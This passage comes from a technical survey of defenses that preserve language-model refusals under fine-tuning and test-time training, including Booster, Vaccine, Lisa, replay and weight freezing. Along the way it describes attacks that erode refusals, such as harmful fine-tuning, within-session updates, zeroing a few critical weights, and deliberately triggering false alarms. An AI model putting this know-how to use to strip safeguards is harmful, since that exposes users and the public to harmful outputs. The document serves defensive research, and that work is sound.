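so the drop is about $\alpha \|g\|$ and the penalty is about $\lambda \alpha \|\nabla h(w)\|$. With the default settings, $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, Booster adds half the norm of the harmful gradient to the loss. It pushes the model towards a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat and a small step in any direction changes it little.

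Each training step needs three passes: one for $\nabla f$, one for $\nabla h$ at the current weights and one for $\nabla h$ at the weights $w'$ after the simulated step. The update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \left( \nabla f(w) + \lambda \left[ \nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w') \right] \right).$$

This ignores how the simulated step itself depends on $w$, because accounting for that would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. The omission matters little when $\alpha$ is small. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $h$, then $\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w') \approx \alpha H g / \|g\|$, which is $\alpha$ times the gradient of $\|g\|$, so the simplified update still pushes $\|g\|$ down.

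The harmful loss can be flat without being high. It was 3.92 after ordinary safety training but only 1.74 after Booster. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a typical token of a harmful answer had a probability of about 2% after ordinary safety training and 18% after Booster. The Booster model still refuses, but harmful answers start out much less suppressed. Huang and colleagues call this strange and only conjecture about the cause.

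TAR, a defense from about the same time, simulates several steps of harmful training and trains the model to remain safe afterward. The Booster team tried a related objective that rewarded a high harmful loss after the simulated step, but the model collapsed into repeating a single word. They found that training stayed stable when they instead penalized how much the step lowered that loss.

The table compares the harmful scores from the two papers, in percent, for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of film reviews and harmful data.

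| Harmful share | Vaccine tests: ordinary safety training | Vaccine tests: Vaccine | Booster tests: ordinary safety training | Booster tests: Vaccine | Booster tests: Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

The Booster tests used 5,000 alignment examples and the Vaccine tests 2,000, which may explain much of the difference in the first row. In the Booster tests, Booster did clearly better once the data contained harmful examples, and accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 93%. When 10% of the data were harmful, it also reduced the harmful score from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma 2 9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2 7B.

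Booster did much worse when the customer's task was to follow general instructions. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests with answers written by GPT-4, it reduced the harmful score only from 40.7% to 36.7%, and Vaccine raised it to 43.4%. These runs lasted about 7,000 steps instead of 2,000, so the cause may be the longer training rather than the type of task. Either cause would be a problem for a deployed assistant, because its users mostly send everyday requests and keep sending them.

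Results also depend heavily on the settings. A simulated step of 0.01 or 0.1 gave harmful scores of 4.7% and 8.3%, but a step of 0.5 gave 72.4%, far worse than no defense. A provider who expects long sessions therefore can't prepare for them just by simulating a bigger step. Booster kept the harmful score at 5.1% with 50 harmful examples, but the score was 54.0% with 20. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this sensitivity to settings as a weakness of both defenses.

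### What happened with more training

In the Booster tests, the harmful score rose for every method as the dataset grew and training took more steps, even with the harmful share fixed at 10%. This suggests that longer training may increase the risk.

| Training examples | Approximate steps | Ordinary safety training (%) | Vaccine (%) | Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
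| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

By the last row, Vaccine's advantage has almost disappeared. Booster's is still large, but half of the answers with Booster are harmful. Both defenses seem to delay the damage more than they prevent it.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs for three epochs (3,375 steps) at three learning rates. An automated judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

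In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.01 to 0.39. All six defended Llama-3.1 models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. One defense, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one model, but that model was much less capable to begin with.

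Zloczower and colleagues say the defenses fail because each protects the model only near its original weights or along a short simulated attack, and further training moves the model out of that region. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. Their attack was harsher than most user-driven updates because every example contained a harmful answer. The learning rate also started at zero and rose gradually, so the early measurements can't show what a few steps at the full learning rate would do.

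Other teams have had trouble reproducing Vaccine's benefit. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared both defenses with their own method on Llama-2-7B with 20% harmful data. Booster reduced the harmful score on all four customer tasks, including from 36.3% to 14.3% on the film reviews. Vaccine raised it on three of the four, including from 36.3% to 44.2% on the reviews and from 39.5% to 55.9% on AlpacaEval. The team fine-tuned with a different batch size and may have chosen Vaccine's settings differently, but a defense that raises the harmful score under such small changes is hard to recommend.

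Combining the two defenses doesn't help much. When the Booster team combined them using only 500 alignment examples, the average harmful score was 41.2%, against 45.1% for Booster alone. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, built their own combination and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples for one epoch. Before this training, every version of the model refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards the Booster version refused 50%, the Vaccine version 30% and the combination 20%, though a second run of the combination gave 40%. The test used only ten prompts and had no undefended model for comparison, so the ranking means very little. The drop from 100% is more informative, because every version stopped refusing at least half the prompts.

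Defenses that make a model resist further training may also leave it open to other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers can often get past such defenses, including TAR, without any fine-tuning.

### Antibody adds weights to the examples

Antibody, by Nguyen and colleagues, starts from the same idea of a flat harmful loss. It defines sharpness as the gap between the harmful loss at the current weights and the lowest harmful loss within a small distance of them, and estimates that lowest point with one normalized step. This reproduces Booster's penalty, but Antibody recalculates the penalty's strength at every step, adding only as much as it needs to keep reducing the sharpness. It also trains the model to refuse with the weights that the simulated harmful step would produce.

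A flat start is not enough by itself, because even small harmful gradients accumulate over many updates. Antibody therefore also changes the fine-tuning. For each example, with request $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, it compares the probability of the answer with that of a generic refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{p(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad \text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

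where the sum runs over the training batch and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. A well-aligned model finds a refusal likelier than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores and contribute little. With $\tau = 1$, for instance, a benign example scoring 2 and a harmful one scoring $-2$ would get weights of about 98% and 2%.

On mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful data, ordinary safety training gave a harmful score of 23.9%. Adding the flatness penalty reduced it to 13.0%, the weights then reduced it to 4.4%, and the refusal training reduced it to 1.2%. As training increased from 10 to 100 epochs, Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10%, while Booster's rose substantially. AlpacaEval was again the difficult case, with a harmful score of 24.2%.

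Much of this improvement would not carry over to a model that learns one message at a time. The weights in a batch add up to 1, so an example that is alone in its batch gets a weight of 1, however harmful it is. The score also requires an answer, and a user's query has none. A provider could replace the relative weight with a fixed threshold, but the method would then be a form of screening.

Antibody is better suited to shared updates, because the provider can put many people's data in one batch. A benign majority would then outweigh the harmful examples. The method would still need adapting to systems like Cursor's, which learn from rewards.

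### A budget for drift

If Vaccine's parameter $\rho$ is treated as the amount of embedding drift the model can tolerate, it gives a rough way to estimate how many updates would reach that limit. Suppose the tolerance is 2, one of the values in the Vaccine experiments, and each update shifts the embeddings by 0.1. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody seems to have published the drift per update for test-time training.

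If $d_i$ is the drift from update $i$, the total drift $D_k$ after $k$ updates satisfies

$$D_k^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \|d_i\|^2 + 2 \sum_{i<j} d_i \cdot d_j.$$

When every update pushes in the same direction, the drifts add up to $0.1k$, and the model reaches its tolerance of 2 after 20 updates. When the directions are random and independent, the products $d_i \cdot d_j$ average to zero, so the total is about $0.1\sqrt{k}$ and the model takes about 400 updates to reach the same tolerance.

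Real messages will fall in between, probably nearer to the low end than one might expect. Suppose the average cosine between two updates' drifts is only 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Then $D_k^2 \approx 0.01\,[k + 0.1\,k(k-1)]$, which reaches $2^2 = 4$ after about 59 updates. Even a slight tendency to drift in the same direction means far fewer updates are needed to reach the limit, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of updates.

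For a per-request update, the budget resets with each request. A few steps on a short question would use little of it, but an input of 128,000 tokens takes about 128 steps in the system that Tandon and colleagues built. On these numbers, 128 steps are well within the budget if they are unrelated, but exceed it if their average cosine is 0.1. A long document on one subject is unlikely to produce unrelated steps.

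Within a session, the eleven updates in Feng and colleagues' attack could cause a drift of at most 1.1, so Vaccine would in principle protect against the whole attack. A hundred related messages could exceed its tolerance. The provider can restore the full tolerance at any time by discarding the adapter, but this also erases what the model has learned from the conversation.

Each update to a shared model starts from the previous update, not from the original hardened model. Suppose a provider released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, and each release shifted the embeddings by 0.1. The budget would last about four days if the shifts all pointed the same way and about twelve weeks if their directions were random. Each release trains on billions of tokens, so the real shift is probably larger. The provider could harden the model again from time to time, but then the defense would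 no longer be applied only once. In the Booster tests, safety training for a 7-billion-parameter model took 1.9 hours, compared with half an hour without the defense.

The tolerance $\rho$ is not a sharp boundary, although the calculation above treats it as one. Vaccine trains against an approximate worst case, so drift in most other directions should do less damage, and refusals may survive well beyond a drift of 2. Staying within the tolerance doesn't guarantee that they survive, either. The calculation is most useful for showing that a provider would have to measure the drift per update on its own alignment examples and how strongly successive drifts point the same way.

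### What Booster should do against updates on queries

Booster simulates training on harmful answers, whereas a user who can only type messages supplies questions. It should still offer some protection, for a simple geometric reason. By the first-order formula used earlier for Feng and colleagues' attack, an update that moves the weights by $\Delta w$ reduces the harmful loss by about $-\langle \Delta w, \nabla h(w) \rangle$. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

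$$h(w) - h(w + \Delta w) \;\lesssim\; \|\Delta w\|\, \|\nabla h(w)\|.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the update was trained on. If Booster makes the harmful gradient ten times smaller, the most that an update of a given size can change the harmful loss, to first order, is also ten times smaller.

In the earlier two-weight example, the gradient for a harmful answer was $(2, 1)$, and moving the adapter by $(0.6, 0.3)$ raised the answer's probability from 1% to about 4.5%. That was the worst case for a movement of that size, because it pointed along the gradient. With a gradient of $(0.2, 0.1)$, the same movement would add only 0.15 to the log-probability, raising the probability to about 1.2%. To raise it further, an attacker would have to move the weights further, but the provider controls the learning rate and the number of steps.

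Nobody has tested this inference, and it could fail in several places. The bound uses the gradient at the starting weights, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and the first-order formula's error grows with the square of the distance. A session that moves the weights ten times as far as Booster's simulated step makes that error a hundred times larger. The damage can also appear suddenly. When Antonelli and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama 3 8B on five examples of compliance, the best-of-ten success rate was still 2% after one step, the same as before training, and 94% after two.

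The request may also be unlike anything in the provider's harmful dataset. Booster shrinks the average gradient over a batch of harmful examples, but that average can be small because large gradients cancel out. Two answers with gradients $(5, 0)$ and $(-5, 0)$ average to zero, but an attacker who targets only one of them still has a gradient of length 5. Feng and colleagues designed sessions that target a single request in this way. In the published tests, the attacker's examples differed from the provider's but came from the same collection, so the tests don't show how far the flatness extends to new kinds of harm.

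Another problem is that the user's update may train different weights from those Booster trained. Booster does its safety training through an adapter $BA$. If $G$ is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the full weight matrix, the adapter's own gradients are $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$. Shrinking these gradients constrains $G$ only in the directions that this adapter covers. If a session starts a new adapter with a different matrix $A'$, its training depends on $GA'^\top$, which could still be large. Tandon and colleagues' system updates some layers in the last quarter of the network, and these may overlap even less with the weights Booster trained.

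Some evidence suggests that hardening can survive a change of adapter. Huang and colleagues merged Vaccine's adapter into the model before training a new one on user data. On the film reviews, the harmful score was 48.9%, compared with 55.2% when they continued training the same adapter. But Vaccine works on embeddings instead of weight gradients, so the result may not apply to Booster.

The bound also doesn't limit how much less likely a refusal can become, only how much likelier the harmful answers in the dataset can become. In the two-weight example, the refusal's probability fell by about a third, and Booster does nothing specific to prevent that. Vaccine is meant to protect refusals, which would be a good reason to combine the two if Vaccine worked more reliably.

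For shared updates, a smaller gradient mostly delays harmful learning. Reinforcement learning changes the weights by a reward-weighted sum of gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, so a flat harmful loss should slow the learning of harmful answers there too. But training continues, and if users keep rewarding compliance with harmful requests, the model can eventually leave the flat region.

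A direct test would take little new work. Researchers could harden one of Feng and colleagues' four models with Booster, rerun the same sessions with and without updates, and measure how much of the 22-point average rise in best-of-ten success remains. Running the sessions for a hundred messages instead of twelve would show whether the protection lasts. Starting some of them with a new adapter would test the part of the argument that seems most likely to fail.

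## Lisa and other ways of mixing safety data into updates

Vaccine and Booster act once, before any user data arrives, and their protection wears off as training continues. A provider can instead repeat some of the safety training while the model learns from its users. This requires only the alignment dataset and can continue as long as the updates do.

Researchers have tested this approach on uploaded datasets and on short sequences of tasks, but apparently not on a model that trains on each message. Feng and colleagues tried two safeguards against their attack, and neither adds safety data to the updates. The claims below about sessions and shared models are therefore mostly inference.

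### Plain mixing

The simplest method is to shuffle safety examples into the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 20,000 Alpaca instructions and added 100 to 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals written by GPT-3.5. Later papers call this method SafeInstr. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially, with no visible loss on general benchmarks.

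That experiment taught refusals to models that had none, rather than preserving existing refusals under attack. With 2,000 safety examples, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions.

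Mixing requires more safety examples as the user data grows. At 3% of the user data, a job with 20,000 user examples needs 600 safety examples, and one with two million needs 60,000. This adds only a few percent to the computation, but it does so on every job, and the provider must either write more safety examples or repeat the ones it has.

### Lisa: alternating blocks that stay close together

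*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) keeps alignment data and user data separate. The aim is to find weights $w$ that minimize $f(w) + u(w)$, where $f(w)$ is the loss on the alignment dataset and $u(w)$ is the loss on the user's data. The first version trains for $K_1$ steps on alignment data, then for $K_2$ steps on user data, and repeats the cycle.

Alternation works when the alignment blocks are long, but a provider would like them to be short, since the customer is paying for the steps on user data. With 100 alignment steps for every 900 user steps, it achieved little. Huang and colleagues found that the weights moved much further between the end of one block and the end of the next when the alignment blocks were short. They suspect that each long user block moves the weights to values that suit only the user's data, and that the short alignment block can't undo this.

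Lisa adds a penalty for moving away from the point where the previous block ended. If $w_{\text{anchor}}$ stands for that point, the two kinds of block try to minimize

$$\text{alignment block: } f(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\|w - w_{\text{anchor}}\|^2, \qquad \text{user block: } u(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\|w - w_{\text{anchor}}\|^2,$$

and the anchor moves each time the training switches from one to the other.

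The squared distance is called a proximal term, and $\rho$ sets its strength.

A model with a single weight shows why this helps. Let the alignment loss be $w^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and the user loss $(w-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1. The best compromise is 0.5. Suppose that, without the proximal term, the short alignment block moves the weight a tenth of the way to its minimum and the user block moves it nine tenths of the way. The weight then settles at about 0.99 after each user block, almost where the user's data alone would put it. With $\rho = 1$ it settles at 0.91, and with $\rho = 9$ at 0.63. The penalty moves each block's target closer to its starting point and makes the slope towards it steeper, so even a short block gets most of the way to its target. The two datasets then influence the weight about equally, although one gets far fewer steps.

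The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after training on 5,000 examples of film reviews, 10% of them harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 51.6%, and training on alignment data alone gave 34.0%.

| Alignment steps / user steps per cycle | Alternation only (%) | Lisa, $\rho = 1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4 | 39.6 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 |

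Lisa prevented a little under two thirds of the rise with the split that had the smallest drawback. Its harmful score averaged 39.6% across shares of harmful data from 0% to 30%, compared with 48.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, 46.9% for Vaccine and 43.3% for VLGuard, another method that mixes in safety data. Accuracy on the reviews fell by about half a point. Combining Lisa with Vaccine lowered the average harmful score further, to 32.9%, a better result than Vaccine has had elsewhere.

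Lisa reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. On grade-school mathematics, it cut the average harmful score of three models from 51.0% to 36.2%, but Llama-2's accuracy dropped from 22.1% to 17.9%. Protection also weakened as the dataset grew, with a harmful score of 34.8% for 1,000 training examples and 40.2% for 5,000. These are 2024 results on models that gave a harmful answer a third of the time before any attack, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of how safe a current model would be.

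### Lost refusals as forgetting

Neural networks that learn tasks one after another tend to get worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning researchers have spent years developing remedies. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the first task and training on the customer's data as the second, and tests whether those remedies keep the model refusing harmful requests.

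Several of them use replay, meaning that the model revisits stored examples of the old task while learning the new one. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores each harmful request $x$ together with the logits $z$ that the safe model produced for it. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. Training then minimizes

$$\text{loss on user data} + \lambda\, \|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2,$$

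where $f_\theta(x)$ are the current model's logits. The model has to reproduce its old scores for every possible token, which tells it more than a single correct answer would.

A-GEM also stores safety examples but only uses them as a check. If $g_u$ is the gradient on user data and $g_s$ the gradient on stored safety data, a negative inner product means that the user's update would raise the safety loss. A-GEM then removes the conflicting part:

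$$g_u \leftarrow g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s.$$

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores nothing. It penalizes changes in the model's internal representation of the user's own data.

Alssum and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or programming. For methods that need safety examples during fine-tuning, they added a number equal to 5% of the task data. With only benign mathematics data, the attack success rate was 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with DER. The next table shows the results with 10% harmful data. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed where available by the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model refused.

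| Method | Mathematics (%) | Film reviews (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 / 1.3 | 78.3 / 1.0 | 86.9 / 0.9 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 18.0 | 6.6 / 8.5 | 1.2 / 23.5 |
| DER | 2.3 / 14.4 | 5.9 / 8.9 | 1.7 / 16.1 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 3.0 | 2.1 / 1.4 | 4.3 / 2.1 |

Lisa looks far stronger here than in its own paper. The starting model was much safer, and it had less time to lose that safety because training lasted three epochs instead of 20 or more. Plain mixing also does well, which suggests that having good safety data in the updates matters more than the exact method of using it.

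I would not rely on LwF, although it seems to offer safety with almost no downside, because its attack success rate on mathematics jumped to 55.6% when the harmful share of the data rose to 20%. Its attack success rates with 10% harmful data are also identical to those with clean data on all three tasks, so a copying error is possible. The rates for DER and Lisa rose slowly, to 4.8% and 7.1% with 30% harmful data. On Mistral-7B with 10% harmful data, DER's rate was lower than Lisa's, at 7.1% against 19.5%.

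A stream of user inputs is more like a long series of tasks than a single task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summarization and science questions in turn. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples, which raised the number of updates per task from 936 to 1,032. They compared training on the stored answers with training to match the original model's logits.

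Training on the answers lowered Mistral's attack success rate by an average of 51 percentage points from its starting level, but raised refusals of harmless prompts on a hard benchmark by 53 points. Matching the logits lowered attack success by 5 points and raised those refusals by 5. The difference makes sense, because each repetition of the example refusals teaches the model to refuse more, while matching the old logits only trains it to stay as it was. Staying the same is probably the better target for a model that never stops updating, provided it was safe enough to begin with.

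### What a safety step costs in a stream

Lisa never needs the whole user dataset, so the provider can run a safety block whenever some user data has arrived, then continue fine-tuning. The overhead was small in the published tests. A thousand steps took 125 seconds, compared with 116 for ordinary fine-tuning, and Lisa used 3 GB of extra memory regardless of the amount of data.

In a session like those of Feng and colleagues, with eleven updates of one step each, adding one safety step after each update raises the total from 11 steps to 22. At the speed of the Lisa tests, about 0.125 seconds per step for a 7-billion-parameter model and a batch of five, the safety steps add 1.4 seconds over the session. The user may not notice the added time, because in this protocol the update follows the reply, but the provider would notice the extra computation. If a user message has 50 tokens and a safety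 example has 200, each safety batch of five contains 1,000 tokens, so the service trains on twenty times as much safety text as user text.

However, Lisa's proximal term does nothing when each block is one step long. Its gradient is $\rho(w - w_{\text{anchor}})$, where the anchor is the model's weights at the end of the previous block. The model still has those weights when it takes the block's only step, so the gradient is zero. Lisa then becomes plain alternation, which needed long alignment blocks to work well. Alternation may still perform better here than it did with blocks of hundreds of steps, because the model can't drift far before the next alignment step.

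The provider could restore the penalty by anchoring the model to its weights at the start of the session. The Lisa tests include a setup close to this, which uses the proximal term but no alignment data. The average harmful score was 32.5%, lower than full Lisa's 39.6%, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.0%. Much of Lisa's safety therefore seems to come from limiting where the weights can move, while the safety data seems mainly to let the model learn more within that limit.

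When a model updates during a request, the user has to wait for any extra safety steps. If a long document triggers 128 updates, one safety step after each would add 16 seconds at the same speed. One safety step for every nine updates would add a little under 2 seconds, which is tolerable, but the protection would be weaker.

For a shared update, the harder problem is getting enough safety data. If a release trains on a billion tokens and the provider wants safety examples to equal 5% of that, it needs 50 million tokens, or 250,000 examples of 200 tokens each. With only 5,000 examples, it would have to repeat each one 50 times per release, or about 240 times a day with a release every five hours. This adds only 5% to the computation, but a model that sees the same refusals that often may just memorize them.

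A provider can also run training separately from conversations with users. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that stores a model's recent interactions in a replay buffer, trains an adapter on one GPU while another serves users, and loads the new adapter when it is ready. The buffer contains the model's own attempts at tasks, not safety examples, but a provider could add some. The provider could also delay loading each new adapter until the safety steps had run, so that no one would use a model that has been updated but not yet corrected.

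### When the users outweigh the safety data

A safety step has to undo what the user's updates have done since the last one. A simple model shows when it can. Let $p$ be the probability that the model refuses some harmful request, and let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rises as refusal becomes likelier. One step of training on a refusal raises $z$ by $\eta(1-p)$. This is large when the model rarely refuses and close to zero when it nearly always does. If each user update lowers $z$ by $c$, and $k$ of them come before each safety step, refusals settle where the two effects cancel:

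$$\eta(1-p) = kc, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{kc}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, one safety step per user update keeps the refusal rate at 90%. With one safety step for every nine user updates, Lisa's default ratio, it falls to 10%. If $kc$ is larger than $\eta$, refusals eventually disappear. Real updates won't have a constant effect, but the example shows that a fixed schedule of safety steps that is more than enough for one user can fail against another.

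The user has some influence over $c$. The update rule in Feng and colleagues' experiments gives more weight to messages that the model predicts poorly. A message with an average negative log-probability of 5 per token gets about 7.4 times the weight of one at 3. Their optimizer rescales gradients, which dampens the difference, but an attacker could still try to write text with a large effect. The provider can cap the size of each user update, add safety steps when the loss on safety data rises, or choose which messages to learn from.

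Watching the safety loss only works if the stored requests resemble the attacker's. In Feng and colleagues' sessions, the adapted weights made harmful answers more likely on the target request but had little effect on other requests. If the safety batch were drawn from those other requests, the model would still refuse them. $1-p$ would then be close to zero on every stored example, so the safety step would barely move the weights, even as the model became less likely to refuse the target request. I think this is the most serious weakness of replay within a session.

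Adding more safety examples from the same collection may not help. In tests of fine-tuning on mathematics, *DataRx* (2026) found that a larger share of examples from BeaverTails, the collection Lisa uses, made models less safe, perhaps because many of them are noisy. With a cleaner collection, a few examples helped a lot, but adding more sometimes raised attack success again. *DataRx* suggests that the model overfits to the kinds of risk in the set.

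Formulaic refusals may be especially fragile. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that a stock phrase used to answer thousands of different requests sits apart from the rest of what the model has learned, so later training easily overwrites it. Answers that engage with the request and explain the problem lasted longer. A provider that no longer has the original alignment data, or needs more of it, could have the model generate some, as *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes. In a system with shared updates, a frozen early version of the model should write these examples, since a model whose refusals have already weakened would write examples with similarly weak refusals.

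Choosing safety examples similar to the current conversation would cover the attacker's request better, but when a nurse asks about overdose thresholds, the chosen examples would train the model to refuse the nurse's next question. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) proposes scoring replay methods by the rate of correct refusals minus a multiple of the rate of wrongful ones, so that a method can't score well by refusing everything. The buffer should probably also contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made these 30% of their buffer, but training on the stored answers still caused heavy over-refusal, so they are not a complete remedy.

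### Learning from attacks as they happen

A service could collect its safety examples from the attacks it receives instead of relying on a fixed set. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this. After the model writes an answer, a small classifier uses the model's internal state to detect whether a jailbreak has succeeded. If so, the system pairs the request with a refusal, stores the pair and takes one training step on an adapter in the last 15 layers. Each step also includes 40 ordinary questions with normal answers, to discourage over-refusal. The system also retrains the classifier on the new case.

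The test streams contained equal numbers of jailbreaks and ordinary requests. One text attack got past Llama-3-8B 94.3% of the time without the defense and 1.0% with it. Against Llama-2-7B, the rate fell from 99.2% to 2.6%. In both cases, no attack succeeded in the second half of the stream. Training took about 12% of the computing time, but the defended system still ran faster than the undefended model because refusals are short.

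This defense uses test-time training to resist jailbreaks. It would not stop Feng and colleagues' attack within a session, because the harmful answer comes in reply to the last message, before the model can learn from it. A shared model could benefit more, because the second attacker would face a model that had learned from the first. But the learning can be narrow. After a model had adapted to harmful requests hidden in simple images, the researchers froze it and tried a more elaborate image attack, which succeeded 84.3% of the time.

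On Llama-3, the detector caught only 40% of successful jailbreaks, yet almost none succeeded. The likely explanation is the small count. In a stream with 520 jailbreaks, a 1.0% success rate means about five successes, of which the detector would have caught two. A couple of training steps were apparently enough to end the attack. Missed detections therefore matter little when the same attack is repeated, but an attacker who needs only one answer, or changes method each time, gets through. If the service also trains on its users' messages, a missed jailbreak becomes ordinary training data.

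False alarms worry me more, because a training step on a harmless request changes the model as much as a step on a real attack. Yu and colleagues saw this in a version of their system whose detector relied on the same weights that refusal training was changing. The detector got worse and flagged ordinary requests, so the model learned to refuse them. On Llama-3, this version refused 19.7% of ordinary requests. The full system, whose detector reads a layer below the ones being trained, refused 0.2%.

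Attacks are rare in a real service, so even an excellent detector could flag mostly harmless requests. In one test the full system wrongly flagged 0.1% of cases. At that rate, a million harmless requests a day would produce 1,000 false alarms. If 100 jailbreaks succeeded on the same day and the detector caught them all, ten out of every eleven refusal steps would still teach the model to refuse something harmless. The ordinary questions in each step would counteract some of this, but the tests used an equal mix of attacks and harmless requests, so they can't show how much.

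Someone could also set off the alarm on purpose, for example by asking for fiction that reads like a successful jailbreak, and make a shared model less useful to everyone. A provider that releases a new version every few hours has time to check each alarm with a slower, more accurate classifier before training on it. There is less time to check within a session, but a mistaken refusal goes away when the adapter is discarded.

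## Freezing or restricting safety-critical parameters

Replay restores refusals after user updates have weakened them. A provider could instead prevent the updates from changing the weights that produce refusals. This requires little or no safety data at update time, but it works only if the provider can identify those weights and protecting them is enough to preserve refusals.

Here too, the experiments used one dataset or a few in sequence, and nobody appears to have tested these methods on a model that trains on each message.

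### Locating the weights behind refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2-chat models for weights that matter for refusing but for little else. They gave the model 420 harmful requests, paired with its own refusals, and scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by the average of

$$\left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|,$$

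where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the refusal. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed the same score on ordinary instructions, then kept the weights that ranked near the top for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

The subtraction was essential. When Wei and colleagues zeroed the weights with the highest refusal scores, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests also fell from 58% to about 35%. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so understanding and refusal share many weights. When the researchers left the shared weights alone, zeroing under 3% of all weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. In a similar search over directions in the weight matrices, instead of individual weights, they found that fewer than 100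 of 4,096 were critical.

If refusals depend on so few weights, freezing them seems like a simple defense. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless Alpaca examples. They froze far more than 3% of the weights, choosing those with the highest refusal scores. The table gives attack success rates.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples (%) | 50 examples (%) | 100 examples (%) |
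|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing safety-critical parameters helped when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples but did almost nothing with fifty. Wei and colleagues, following a hypothesis from earlier work, suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

The removal experiment shows that refusals depend on these weights. For freezing to work, the weights would also have to be sufficient to produce refusals on their own, and there is no reason to expect that. Training can still change the inputs to the frozen weights by altering earlier layers, or change how later layers use their outputs.

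### Freezing whole layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results from SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), which freezes a few consecutive layers in the middle of the model. To find these layers, the researchers looked at where the model's internal representations of harmful and normal questions diverge. They then scaled the weights of candidate layers and measured how often the model wrongly refused harmless questions. Models fine-tuned with these layers frozen kept much more of their safety than fully fine-tuned models and performed similarly on the task.

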